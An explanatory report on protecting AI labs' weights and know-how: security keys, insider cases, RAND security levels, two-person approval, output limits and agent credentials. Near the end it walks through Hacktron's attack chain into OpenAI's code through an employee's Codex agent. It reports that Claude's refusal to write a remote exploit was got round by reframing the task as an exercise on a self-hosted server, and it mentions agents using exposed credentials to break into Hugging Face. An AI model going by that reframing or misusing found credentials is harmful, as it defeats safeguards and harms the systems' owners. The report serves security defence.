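A security key protects an employee at a fake login page, however convincing the attacker is. But a caller can still persuade an employee to approve a malicious app or reset a colleague's account, so a lab needs checks for those requests that don't depend on recognizing a voice.

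### Applicants with false identities

In share-offering documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, Anthropic said it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

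Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened. This matters because companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such a filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The quoted warning leaves out how many false applicants there were, what they wanted and whether the company hired any of them.

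A security key can't detect an impostor whom the lab hires. Suppose that someone gets a remote job under a stolen name:

1. The applicant passes the interviews and background check, perhaps with forged documents or someone else answering the questions.
2. The lab mails a laptop and a security key to the address that the applicant gave.
3. The applicant registers the key, and the lab's server stores its public key under the stolen name.
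4. At each login, the key produces a valid signature, and the server lets the applicant in.

The server can verify that the same key has returned, but not that the name on the account is real. Attestation doesn't help because it identifies the key's make, not its owner. The user presence test shows only that somebody touched the key, so an impostor abroad could pay an accomplice to keep the laptop and touch the key when needed.

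The lab has to catch the impostor before it issues the key. It could require new employees to collect their keys in person, and it could then compare their faces with their identity documents and interview recordings. If 500 remote employees joined each year and each trip cost $2,000, travel would come to $1 million a year. The lab would also need candidates' permission to record interviews.

Stricter screening also produces false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 applicants were impostors, a check that caught 90% of impostors and wrongly flagged 1% of honest applicants would flag nine impostors and about 100 honest people. The lab would need to investigate everyone flagged without treating a gap in someone's work history as proof of espionage. One impostor would still get through, so new employees shouldn't have access to anything as valuable as the weights.

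Even perfect identity checks wouldn't detect someone who applies under their own name while working for a foreign government, or an honest employee who is recruited later. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that recruiters rarely begin by asking for secrets. The first contact may happen at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). O'Neill's warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and repeated questions about sensitive work. He was talking mainly about executives, who may ignore a warning once they trust the other person.

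### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, years after the company moved its staff to security keys. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a specialized network card, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

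During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company in China. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Ding had legitimate access, so he didn't have to steal anyone's login, and a security key would have let him in as Google intended. BeyondCorp, Google's system for checking each access request, could have limited which documents he opened, but it couldn't detect what he planned to do with them.

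He still worked at Google about eight months after that series of uploads ended. Prosecutors said he lied when an investigator asked whether he had Google documents on his personal computer. They also said he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was away, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. As with a security key, someone else can use a badge if its owner cooperates.

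Two thousand pages of plain text would be roughly 6 megabytes, although diagrams could make the files much larger. A terabyte of model weights is more than 150,000 times that size. An alarm that detects someone copying model weights could therefore miss someone copying the design of the system that trained them. To catch a theft like Ding's, a lab would need to watch for confidential documents of any size going to personal accounts. That would also flag employees who back up their own notes, so someone would have to distinguish them from thieves.

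In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that he copied personal notes to help him remember his work and that he was a typical Silicon Valley employee planning his own company. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". The trade-secret convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially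 overturned* (2026).

On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. He also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

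The case is good evidence that requiring security keys doesn't stop an insider, but it doesn't show how often insiders steal. It also suggests that a lab shouldn't rely heavily on the courts to deter them. The trial began more than two years after Ding resigned, and a government that wants a model's weights may be able to offer an employee enough to far outweigh the penalties.

### The listening device at OpenAI

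An insider can spy on a lab without using a computer. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that the device was behind a television and wrapped in toilet paper. The Justice Department alleges that the engineer was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Ma. The engineer had worked on a product team and has since left OpenAI. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court ordered the engineer to stay in custody after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia".

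A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true. If they are, a security key would not have helped, because the recording device captured speech. A recording of executives wouldn't contain the weights, but it could reveal the lab's plans or which employees have access to the weights.

In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers argue that the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would also have helped against Ding. But AI researchers often solve problems by reading each other's work, so a lab that hides too much from its staff will make slower progress.

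### Contractors and vendors

Labs also give access to people they don't employ. How well a key protects that access depends on whose login system and whose computer the person uses.

A lab can require contractors to log in to its systems with security keys that it issues, as Google does with its whole workforce. This gives contractors the same protection against phishing as employees. But keys don't stop malware, and the lab may not know whether a contractor's laptop from another company is infected. The lab could issue laptops too. This costs more and annoys contractors who serve several clients, but it is worth doing for anyone who can reach sensitive research.

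If a vendor keeps a lab's data on its own systems, the lab can often require its own employees to log in through single sign-on with a hardware security key. But the lab doesn't control how the vendor's staff log in, and they may be able to read the same data. The 2023 breach at Okta exposed Cloudflare this way, even though Cloudflare strictly required its own employees to use keys.

Huxiu reports a test of a third-party system used by Anthropic in which the testers reached meeting notes and pay information within 12 hours. The test shows that a supplier can hold sensitive information about a lab's staff even if it has no access to the models. An attacker who knows what someone earns and which meetings they attend can write a much more convincing phishing message. Huxiu doesn't explain how the testers got in, so it isn't clear whether a security key would have stopped them.

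Before signing a contract, a lab could ask whether the vendor requires hardware security keys for its own administrators and helpdesk, and how it handles lost keys. Small vendors may not be able to meet a frontier lab's standard. The lab can then send them less data, which is often easier than fixing their security.

### How labs vet and watch their staff

Security keys can't distinguish an honest employee from a spy, so labs are also spending money on personnel security. According to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report of 24 November 2026, Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

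OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces", and private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

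SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and tougher vetting of staff. The company reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Neither vetting nor security keys stop distillation, because anyone with access to the public service can collect its answers.

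Separate offices limit what an employee can overhear or record, but wouldn't have stopped a visitor authorized to be on the executive floor from hiding a device. Vetting is the main defense against false applicants, and monitoring is more useful against someone like Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before he began stealing.

These measures cost much more than keys. According to figures Ma cites from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so salaries for 33 people would total roughly $6.6 million to $16.5 million a year. Two basic keys for each of 5,000 employees would cost about $200,000.

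OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years of experience and an American security clearance, according to Huxiu. The investigator would interview people as well as search logs and access records and check hardware, software and vendors for threats. In early 2024, OpenAI had advertised a more junior version of the job that required three years of experience.

Monitoring can also discourage employees from raising legitimate concerns. Huxiu links the new hiring partly to leaks and mentions that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation, though the researchers dispute the company's account. If employees think an internal-risk team will treat any contact with outsiders as a leak, they may stop reporting safety problems. A lab can reduce this risk by giving staff a protected way to raise concerns and having someone outside the security team review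 dismissals.

Huxiu also reports that security officers recommend lie detector tests and checks on employees' finances and social lives. Financial checks could reveal someone vulnerable to bribery, but they are intrusive, and lie detectors are too unreliable to decide whom a lab should trust. Limiting each employee's access is more useful, because it restricts what a spy can steal even if the lab never identifies them.

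### Which attempts would a key have stopped?

The verdicts below assume that the account accepts no login method weaker than a key.

| Attempt | How the attacker got in or tried to | Would a required key have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Unclear | Only if the hacker used a phished login |
| Emails to people at an American AI organization, 2024 | Malware | No |
| Impersonation of an Anthropic employee and others, 2026 | Password theft | Yes, if the targets' own accounts required keys |
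| Same campaign | Malware | No |
| Applicants to Anthropic under false names | Getting hired | No, the lab would issue the impostor a key |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | His own authorized access | No, Google already required keys |
| Alleged listening device at OpenAI, 2026 | Physical access to a meeting room | No |
| Test of a third-party system used by Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear, and the vendor might have to require the key |

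## How far does a login control protect model weights?

A required security key stops an outsider from logging in with a phished password, but someone who wants a lab's model weights has many other ways to get them. RAND defines five security levels for protecting weights and introduces hardware keys at the second. The higher levels mostly take advantage of the fact that hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights to do their job, whereas many people need their email.

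### Where the key sits on RAND's scale

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. One is social engineering, which shares a category with guessing passwords, finding exposed passwords, and using one stolen login to reach another. The other eight categories cover threats such as software flaws, compromised suppliers, break-ins, and bribery. Some attacks are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip to control a computer remotely. Very few attackers could attempt others, such as a military takeover of a data center.

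Requiring a security key works against fake login pages, guessed passwords and exposed passwords. If the lab also removes every weaker way of logging in, it addresses about four of the 38 attack routes on the list. The key covers only part of social engineering, because a caller can still persuade an employee to approve a malicious app.

This count understates the security key's value because it gives phishing the same weight as an armed break-in, though phishing is far more common. But an attacker needs only one open route, and RAND warns that strong defenses in one category don't make up for gaps in another.

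Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions, which include rough limits on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions that affect access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | A second factor, usually a text message or an app |
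| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, fewer people with access, two-person approval |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with state resources, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, a 24-hour wait before sensitive code changes |
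| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, no way to recover a lost key |

Under RAND's SL2, employees must use a security key whenever they read the weights directly, work with code that can reach them, or change code or settings that affect security. They must touch the key for every such action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch. This is much stricter than logging in once a day. A thief with a stolen session token would be stopped at the first sensitive action, but malware on the employee's laptop could still wait for the next touch and use it.

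At SL2, the whole development team can have access to the weights, and the threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level. Defenses against insiders also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, because both attackers start with a valid login. At SL3, RAND therefore calls for professional testers to attack the lab using real employee credentials.

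SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. A security key can be part of one layer, so from SL3 upward a lab has to plan for the login to fail.

### Many mailboxes and one set of files

Most of the employee accounts Google protected were of moderate value, and Google could lose one without losing the rest. A lab's weights are a few very large files, and an attacker who copies them once has the whole model.

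However, a lab can restrict its weights in ways that would make email useless, because employees have to be able to open, search and forward any message. An attacker could copy a 5-gigabyte mailbox in 40 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Slowing the connection to 1 megabit per second would frustrate employees, and the attacker could still copy the mailbox in 11 hours.

Few people need to open the weights, so at SL3 RAND stops even authorized users from reading them directly and offers three alternatives:

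- **A fixed service.** It accepts text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further get a version that also exchanges the numbers needed for training.
- **A server with limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like on it, but only a little data can come out.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers can work freely on computers with no outside connections, but can't carry storage devices in or out.

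The fixed service needs careful design, because even a function that returns only one weight could let someone copy the whole model by calling it once for each weight.

RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. The experts it interviewed disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless a lab cut access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. The exact number matters less when the interfaces are better, because a person who can only ask the model questions is much less dangerous than one who can copy the weights.

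Restricting access to model weights would mainly make work harder for researchers. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights. A lab would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into an isolated room.

The lab must also make sure it has only a few copies. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget about it. A thief who finds one of these can ignore the well-defended original. RAND recommends that labs search their networks for stray copies at SL2 and prevent employees from making their own at SL3.

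### How much do fewer people help?

Suppose that an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of compromising any given person who can read the weights. If $p$ is that chance and $n$ is the number of people, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 1,000 people, this is 63%. With 50 people, it is 4.9%.

The 0.1% risk per person is only an illustration. It is about 40 times the highest rate of account takeover that fits Google's 2018 claim, but it also covers malware, bribery and everything else that keys don't stop. If better logins halved that risk, a lab where 1,000 people can read the weights would still have a 39% chance of at least one compromise. Cutting that number to 50 would lower the chance to about 5%, even without better logins.

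The lab can reduce the risk again by requiring two people for any action that could release the weights. An attacker then has to compromise at least two of the 50:

$$1-(1-p)^{50}-50p(1-p)^{49}\approx 0.12\%$$

This is about 40 times lower than the chance of compromising at least one. But the calculation assumes that attackers treat everyone alike and that each compromise is independent of the others.

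Attackers choose their targets, and if they put all the effort they would have spread over 1,000 people into the remaining 50, each person's chance of being compromised might rise twentyfold, to 2%. The chance of at least one compromise would then be 64%, so the lab would have gained nothing, and the chance of two or more would be 26%. This estimate is too pessimistic for mass phishing, where sending 1,000 messages takes hardly more effort than sending 50. It is more realistic for a spy who has to befriend each target. A lab should therefore spend some of what it saves on protecting the 50, for example by giving them separate computers for sensitive work.

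An attacker who takes over the single sign-on system, or the software that manages employees' laptops, might also compromise all 50 people at once. If that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of two or more compromises rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

An attacker who controls an engineer's account can use it to deceive a colleague by writing in the engineer's name. If this works one time in ten, the chance of compromising a second person is about 0.5%, four times the original figure.

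The 0.12% figure includes two compromises at any time in the same year, but the attacker usually needs both at once, so the risk is lower. If the lab discovered and fixed each compromise within a week, two that happened at random times in the year would have about a 4% chance of overlapping. A patient attacker would try to avoid discovery until both were ready, so the lab might not get the full benefit.

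Requiring a second person adds the most protection when an attacker can't reach both people in the same way. Two engineers who share a team, laptop model and helpdesk offer less protection than an engineer and a member of the security team who use separately managed computers.

### Approving an action with a security key

Under multi-party authorization, two or more people must approve a sensitive action. At SL3, RAND requires it for changes to sensitive code. Every full copy of the weights also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

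Suppose that an engineer needs to copy a model to a new data center. A lab could handle the request like this:

1. The engineer submits a request that names the model, the destination, the number of copies and the reason.
2. The approval system locks the request, so that any later change cancels the approvals.
3. Two other people read it on their own computers. They call the engineer on a number from the company directory to confirm it.
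4. Each of them approves by touching a security key.
5. The server that controls the weights checks that both approvals are valid, match the request and come from two different people on the approved list.
6. The server waits for a set period, so that others can object, and then makes the copy itself. The engineer never handles the file.

The server that controls the weights has to perform the check in step 5. If an ordinary web application did it, an attacker who broke into that application could skip the approvals. RAND also warns about features that let someone force a change through, and about urgent access without proper authorization, which it says is common in systems with a two-person rule. An emergency override that needs only one person lets that person bypass the rule.

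An ordinary touch of the key shows only that someone logged in. To make it approve a particular request, the lab can change the challenge. Instead of a purely random number, the server sends

$$c=\text{hash}(\text{request},\ r)$$

where $r$ is a new random number for each approval. The key's signature then covers this request and no other. If an attacker changed the destination, the server would compute a different $c$ and reject the signature. The attacker couldn't reuse an old approval either, because $r$ would be different. The lab could also store the signatures and later check which keys had approved each copy.

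Most keys have no screen, which is still a problem. Malware on the approver's laptop could display a harmless request while passing the key the challenge for a harmful one, and the server would accept the signature.

A lab can make this harder by giving each approver a separate computer used for almost nothing but approvals. The attacker would then have to infect two of these computers, one for each approver. At SL4, RAND requires very limited computers, such as a Chromebook set up for security, for all sensitive access. A device that showed the request on its own protected screen would be better still, if the approver read it.

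SL4 also adds a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code people use to access the weights. Without it, according to RAND, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The wait gives someone with a clean computer time to notice. It also delays genuine repairs by a day, which is reasonable for code that should rarely change.

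Two-person approval also protects against a dishonest employee, which a login key can't do. The employee would need to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Deceiving one may not be difficult if approvers see dozens of requests a day and have stopped reading them. A lab should therefore save two-person approval for rare actions, such as copying a whole model, and use automatic limits for routine work.

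The same story might also fool both approvers. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service because they expect staff to bypass security in the rush to repair it. At SL5, RAND forbids breaking a security rule even while the service is down. That rule is hard to follow when customers are complaining and an executive is on the phone.

### Slowing down the files

If both the login and the approvals fail, the lab can still limit how fast data leaves. An attacker could take two terabytes of weights (16 trillion bits) in 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

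The thief may not need all the data, though. RAND notes that a model can still work fairly well with only 4 bits for each weight. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits, the thief could take a quarter of the data, which would take 46 days at 1 megabit per second. Part of a model may also be useful. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, which cuts the theft from 185 days to less than three weeks. Skilled state hackers often go undetected for years, so 1 megabit per second is too fast a rate to allow.

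SL4 is much stricter. The hardware limits output, for example through cables that can't carry data quickly, so malware can't raise the limit. RAND suggests limiting output to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, so copying the whole model would take 20 years.

For SL3, RAND gives the example of keeping the limited server's total output below 1% of the weights per year. It also suggests allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. One researcher could take 0.6% of a 2-terabyte model in a year, but all 50 accounts together could take 600 gigabytes, or 30%. An attacker who compromised the single sign-on system might control every account, so the lab needs a limit on the total as well as on each person.

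Output limits are much harder to apply to a model that serves the public. Suppose a million people use it at once and each receives 50 words per second, at about 6 bytes per word. The service then sends out 300 megabytes per second, or 2 terabytes in less than two hours. A limit low enough to stop theft would also shut down the service.

The lab could spread customers over many servers, each with its own limit. But at 25 kilobits per second, a server could handle only about ten of these users. If an attacker controlled a thousand such servers, each could leak a different part of the same model.

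This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. Each view is reasonable for a different kind of model. A strict limit suits a model that a lab uses only for internal research. For a public model, the lab has to rely more on a fixed interface that can return only text.

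A model's output can reveal some of its weights. Researchers with ordinary customer access to several OpenAI models have worked out one component of each, the table of numbers that connects the model's internal calculations to words. That table is a small part of the weights, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way. An employee's security key doesn't prevent such attacks, because the attacker can open a customer account.

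### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features. The acknowledgments list the heads of security at OpenAI and of information security programs elsewhere, and Eric Grosse, who co-wrote Google's 2013 paper about its first experimental key.

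The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the computers that train and run the protected models. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. The lab has to test and sign every program first, and the computers reject anything else.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the attacker. They suggest reducing the data that needs to leave, for example by sending only the model's final answer without its reasoning. Anything too large for the limit has to be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices.

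Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection. That could make it impractical to train one model across several data centers, which would need to exchange large amounts of data. One speculative solution in the draft is to deliver the updates physically once a day. Thiergart and colleagues list training across data centers as a major open question, and the answer could decide whether a lab is willing to adopt the design.

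The argument for a strict output limit mainly concerns a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research, so it largely avoids the problem of serving the public. Much of a model's value in such a lab comes from work inside the company, which is why a strict limit makes more sense there. A lab that still wanted to sell access to the same model would need another solution.

The draft requires two people to authorize sensitive commands. Each lab decides which commands need this dual authorization, with an emphasis on the weights and the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, a member of the most closely vetted of five staff groups.

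The lab can enforce the rule with an approval system like the one above, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person has all of it. In a simple version, one custodian holds a random number $a$ and the other holds $b$, where the real key is

$$k=a\oplus b$$

and $\oplus$ combines the two numbers bit by bit. Either number alone reveals nothing about $k$. This is stronger than an approval system in one respect, because an attacker who breaks the approval software still doesn't have the key. But the computer that combines the two numbers does have it, at least briefly, so the lab has to protect that computer as carefully as the weights.

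The two-person rule also requires at least two authorized people to be present wherever the protected network is accessible. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a determined government, which is one reason they don't want to rely on any one person.

The draft's main authentication rule requires AI chips in an enclave to prove their identity to each other before they exchange data. The chips must also be able to produce a signed record of the software they started with, so that another machine can check it before sending them anything sensitive. The draft doesn't mention security keys or specify how employees should log in. The full standard will add most of the controls in existing government standards, so this omission doesn't make a weak login acceptable. A lab can buy security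 keys in a few weeks, whereas a shielded building or a new chip takes years.

Under RAND's own version of SL5, if someone loses a password or security key that protects the weights, nobody can recover it, and the data it protected is gone. This removes the helpdesk as a target, because the helpdesk cannot restore access. The lab could also lock itself out of its own model, so it would need more than one protected copy, with different custodians.

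Network isolation isn't perfect either. One expert told RAND that classified government networks, which are automatically tested for unintended communications with the internet, have about 300 of them per year. A lab would need to keep testing its enclaves after building them.

### Research know-how

A rival might prefer to steal the methods a lab uses to build its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights and find them much harder to contain than weights. A training method may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it, so a lab can't move it to one guarded server.

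The output limits that protect weights do almost nothing to protect documents. As plain text, the two thousand pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would take 48 seconds to transfer at 1 megabit per second, and only about half an hour under RAND's suggested SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include leaks by former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated social engineering as feasible even for the least capable attackers, and worried most about spies, recruiters and employees who talk too freely.

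Login controls therefore matter more for protecting know-how than for protecting weights. Code, documents and chat are usually behind single sign-on, as Google's internal applications were, and many researchers need to read them every day. The lab can also limit the damage from any one account through compartmentalization, giving people only the information their projects need. An attacker who takes over an account with access to one project's documents then can't use it to open those of other projects.

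Neither measure protects what people say in conversation. Workshop participants thought some of the most valuable ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example was the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, which an expert can explain in a few sentences.

Stolen know-how is also useful in a different way from stolen weights. A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a training method, but can then apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival who stole a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

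A lab can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the fourth level for weights and the second for know-how. This combination is sensible for many labs, because strict protection of know-how affects everyone's daily work. At the highest levels, it could mean isolated offices and limits on where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to. Some researchers would leave rather than accept that, taking their know-how with them.

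## How are the credentials of software and AI agents protected?

A security key signs a login only when someone touches it, but much of the software in an AI lab has to log in with nobody there. A training job reads data and saves checkpoints all night. A build system fetches source code after every change and turns it into runnable programs. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, read code, run experiments and store results. All of these systems use machine credentials, which are keys, tokens or certificates that let software log in without a person. Many of these credentials belong to service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than employees.

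Requiring a touch for each of these logins would be impractical. If 10,000 machines each renewed a login once an hour and each touch took two seconds, the touches would fill about 17 eight-hour shifts a day. The people touching the keys also would not know what they were approving.

A machine credential can be more useful to an attacker than an employee's. RAND's stricter security levels stop people from reading the weights directly, but training jobs still have to write the weights, and the servers that answer customers have to load them. Some software therefore keeps the access that staff have lost. People also leave machine credentials in code, settings files and shared datasets, where anyone who finds one can use it. OpenAI reported that its agents used credentials exposed on the public internet when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

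### From OpenAI's help forum to its internal code

The same month, three researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got into OpenAI's internal code without deceiving anyone. They went through an employee's coding agent. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published in September, the researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini describe a chain with four main steps:

1. **The forum server.** OpenAI's public help forum ran on Discourse, another company's discussion software. Discourse's usual image checker couldn't handle the HEIF format, so the server passed those files to other programs, which relied on a library called libheif. The installed copy lacked a fix that libheif's developers had made the year before. By uploading a specially made image, the researchers could run their own code on the server.
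2. **The single sign-on system.** People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A separate flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system let the researchers use the compromised forum to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there. The same accounts opened Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
3. **The GitHub connection.** One of those people was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's GitHub, the service where it stores code.
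4. **The internal repository.** The researchers had the employee's Codex open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in OpenAI's main internal repository.

The second step didn't require the account holders to click anything, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. Anyone who had logged in to the forum was exposed, and Bradbury (2026) notes in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that this included ordinary users as well as staff.

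The whole attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers began studying Discourse's image uploads on 23 July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the missing fix but couldn't produce a reliable attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and it produced a working attack in about three hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. Plumb adds that Claude at first refused to write an attack on a remote server, so the researchers gave it their own hosted copy of Discourse as a hacking exercise.

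They got into OpenAI's forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July and reported it to the company a few hours later. That afternoon they took over the employee's account, opened the pull request as proof, and stopped at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report, that it had fixed its side. Discourse had its own fix ready on 27 July.

OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty on 1 September and specified that it was for the flaw in OpenAI's own systems, because its bounty program excluded tests on the forum. The Chinese news report *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (第一财经, 2026) describes the whole exercise as authorized testing, which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion.

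A thief could have taken a lot of research know-how. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets" (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). It reportedly held no model weights. OpenAI's own review found that a limited amount of code and information about private repositories had been read. The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive, and that they could in theory also have reached Slack and email accounts that people had connected to ChatGPT or Codex.

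The attack was also cheap. Trent says the AI usage for Hacktron's wider campaign, which included several other companies, cost under $3,000. RAND's SL2 attacker is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, so three people working for three days come close to that level. A lab that protects its know-how only to SL2 should expect attempts like this one.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, 第一财经 reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes a November announcement that Hacktron, an outside firm, would help OpenAI test those connections.

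### Where a touch could have stopped the researchers

The first step didn't involve a login, so a security key couldn't have prevented it. By the second step, the employee had already logged in, and the researchers exploited the resulting access. It wouldn't have mattered whether the employee had used a key, a code or a password.

A security key could have helped if OpenAI had required a new touch of the key before a forum login could open Codex, because the researchers didn't have the employee's key. But the server would have had to enforce this rule separately from the sign-on system, or the same flaw might have let the researchers skip it.

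Codex could also use the GitHub connection without a new login, because the employee's earlier approval still applied. OpenAI could have required a security-key touch for each pull request. That would have blocked the researchers' proof, but it wouldn't have stopped a thief who only wanted to read the code, since reading doesn't require a pull request.

Trent relays Hacktron's point that the crucial flaw was OpenAI's, so any other service that shared the login could have been the way in. According to 第一财经, OpenAI narrowed what forum login tokens could do and canceled the affected tokens and sessions. This resembles origin binding, under which a forum credential should work only at the forum. A security key applies that rule at the login, but the sign-on system has to apply it again to every token it issues afterward.

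### The Codex flaw of March 2026

Codex had already exposed credentials in a different way. On 30 March 2026, Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, disclosed a flaw that could reveal the tokens Codex used to log in to GitHub. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that Codex runs each task in a container, a separate workspace on a server, and uses a short-lived GitHub token to copy the code into it.

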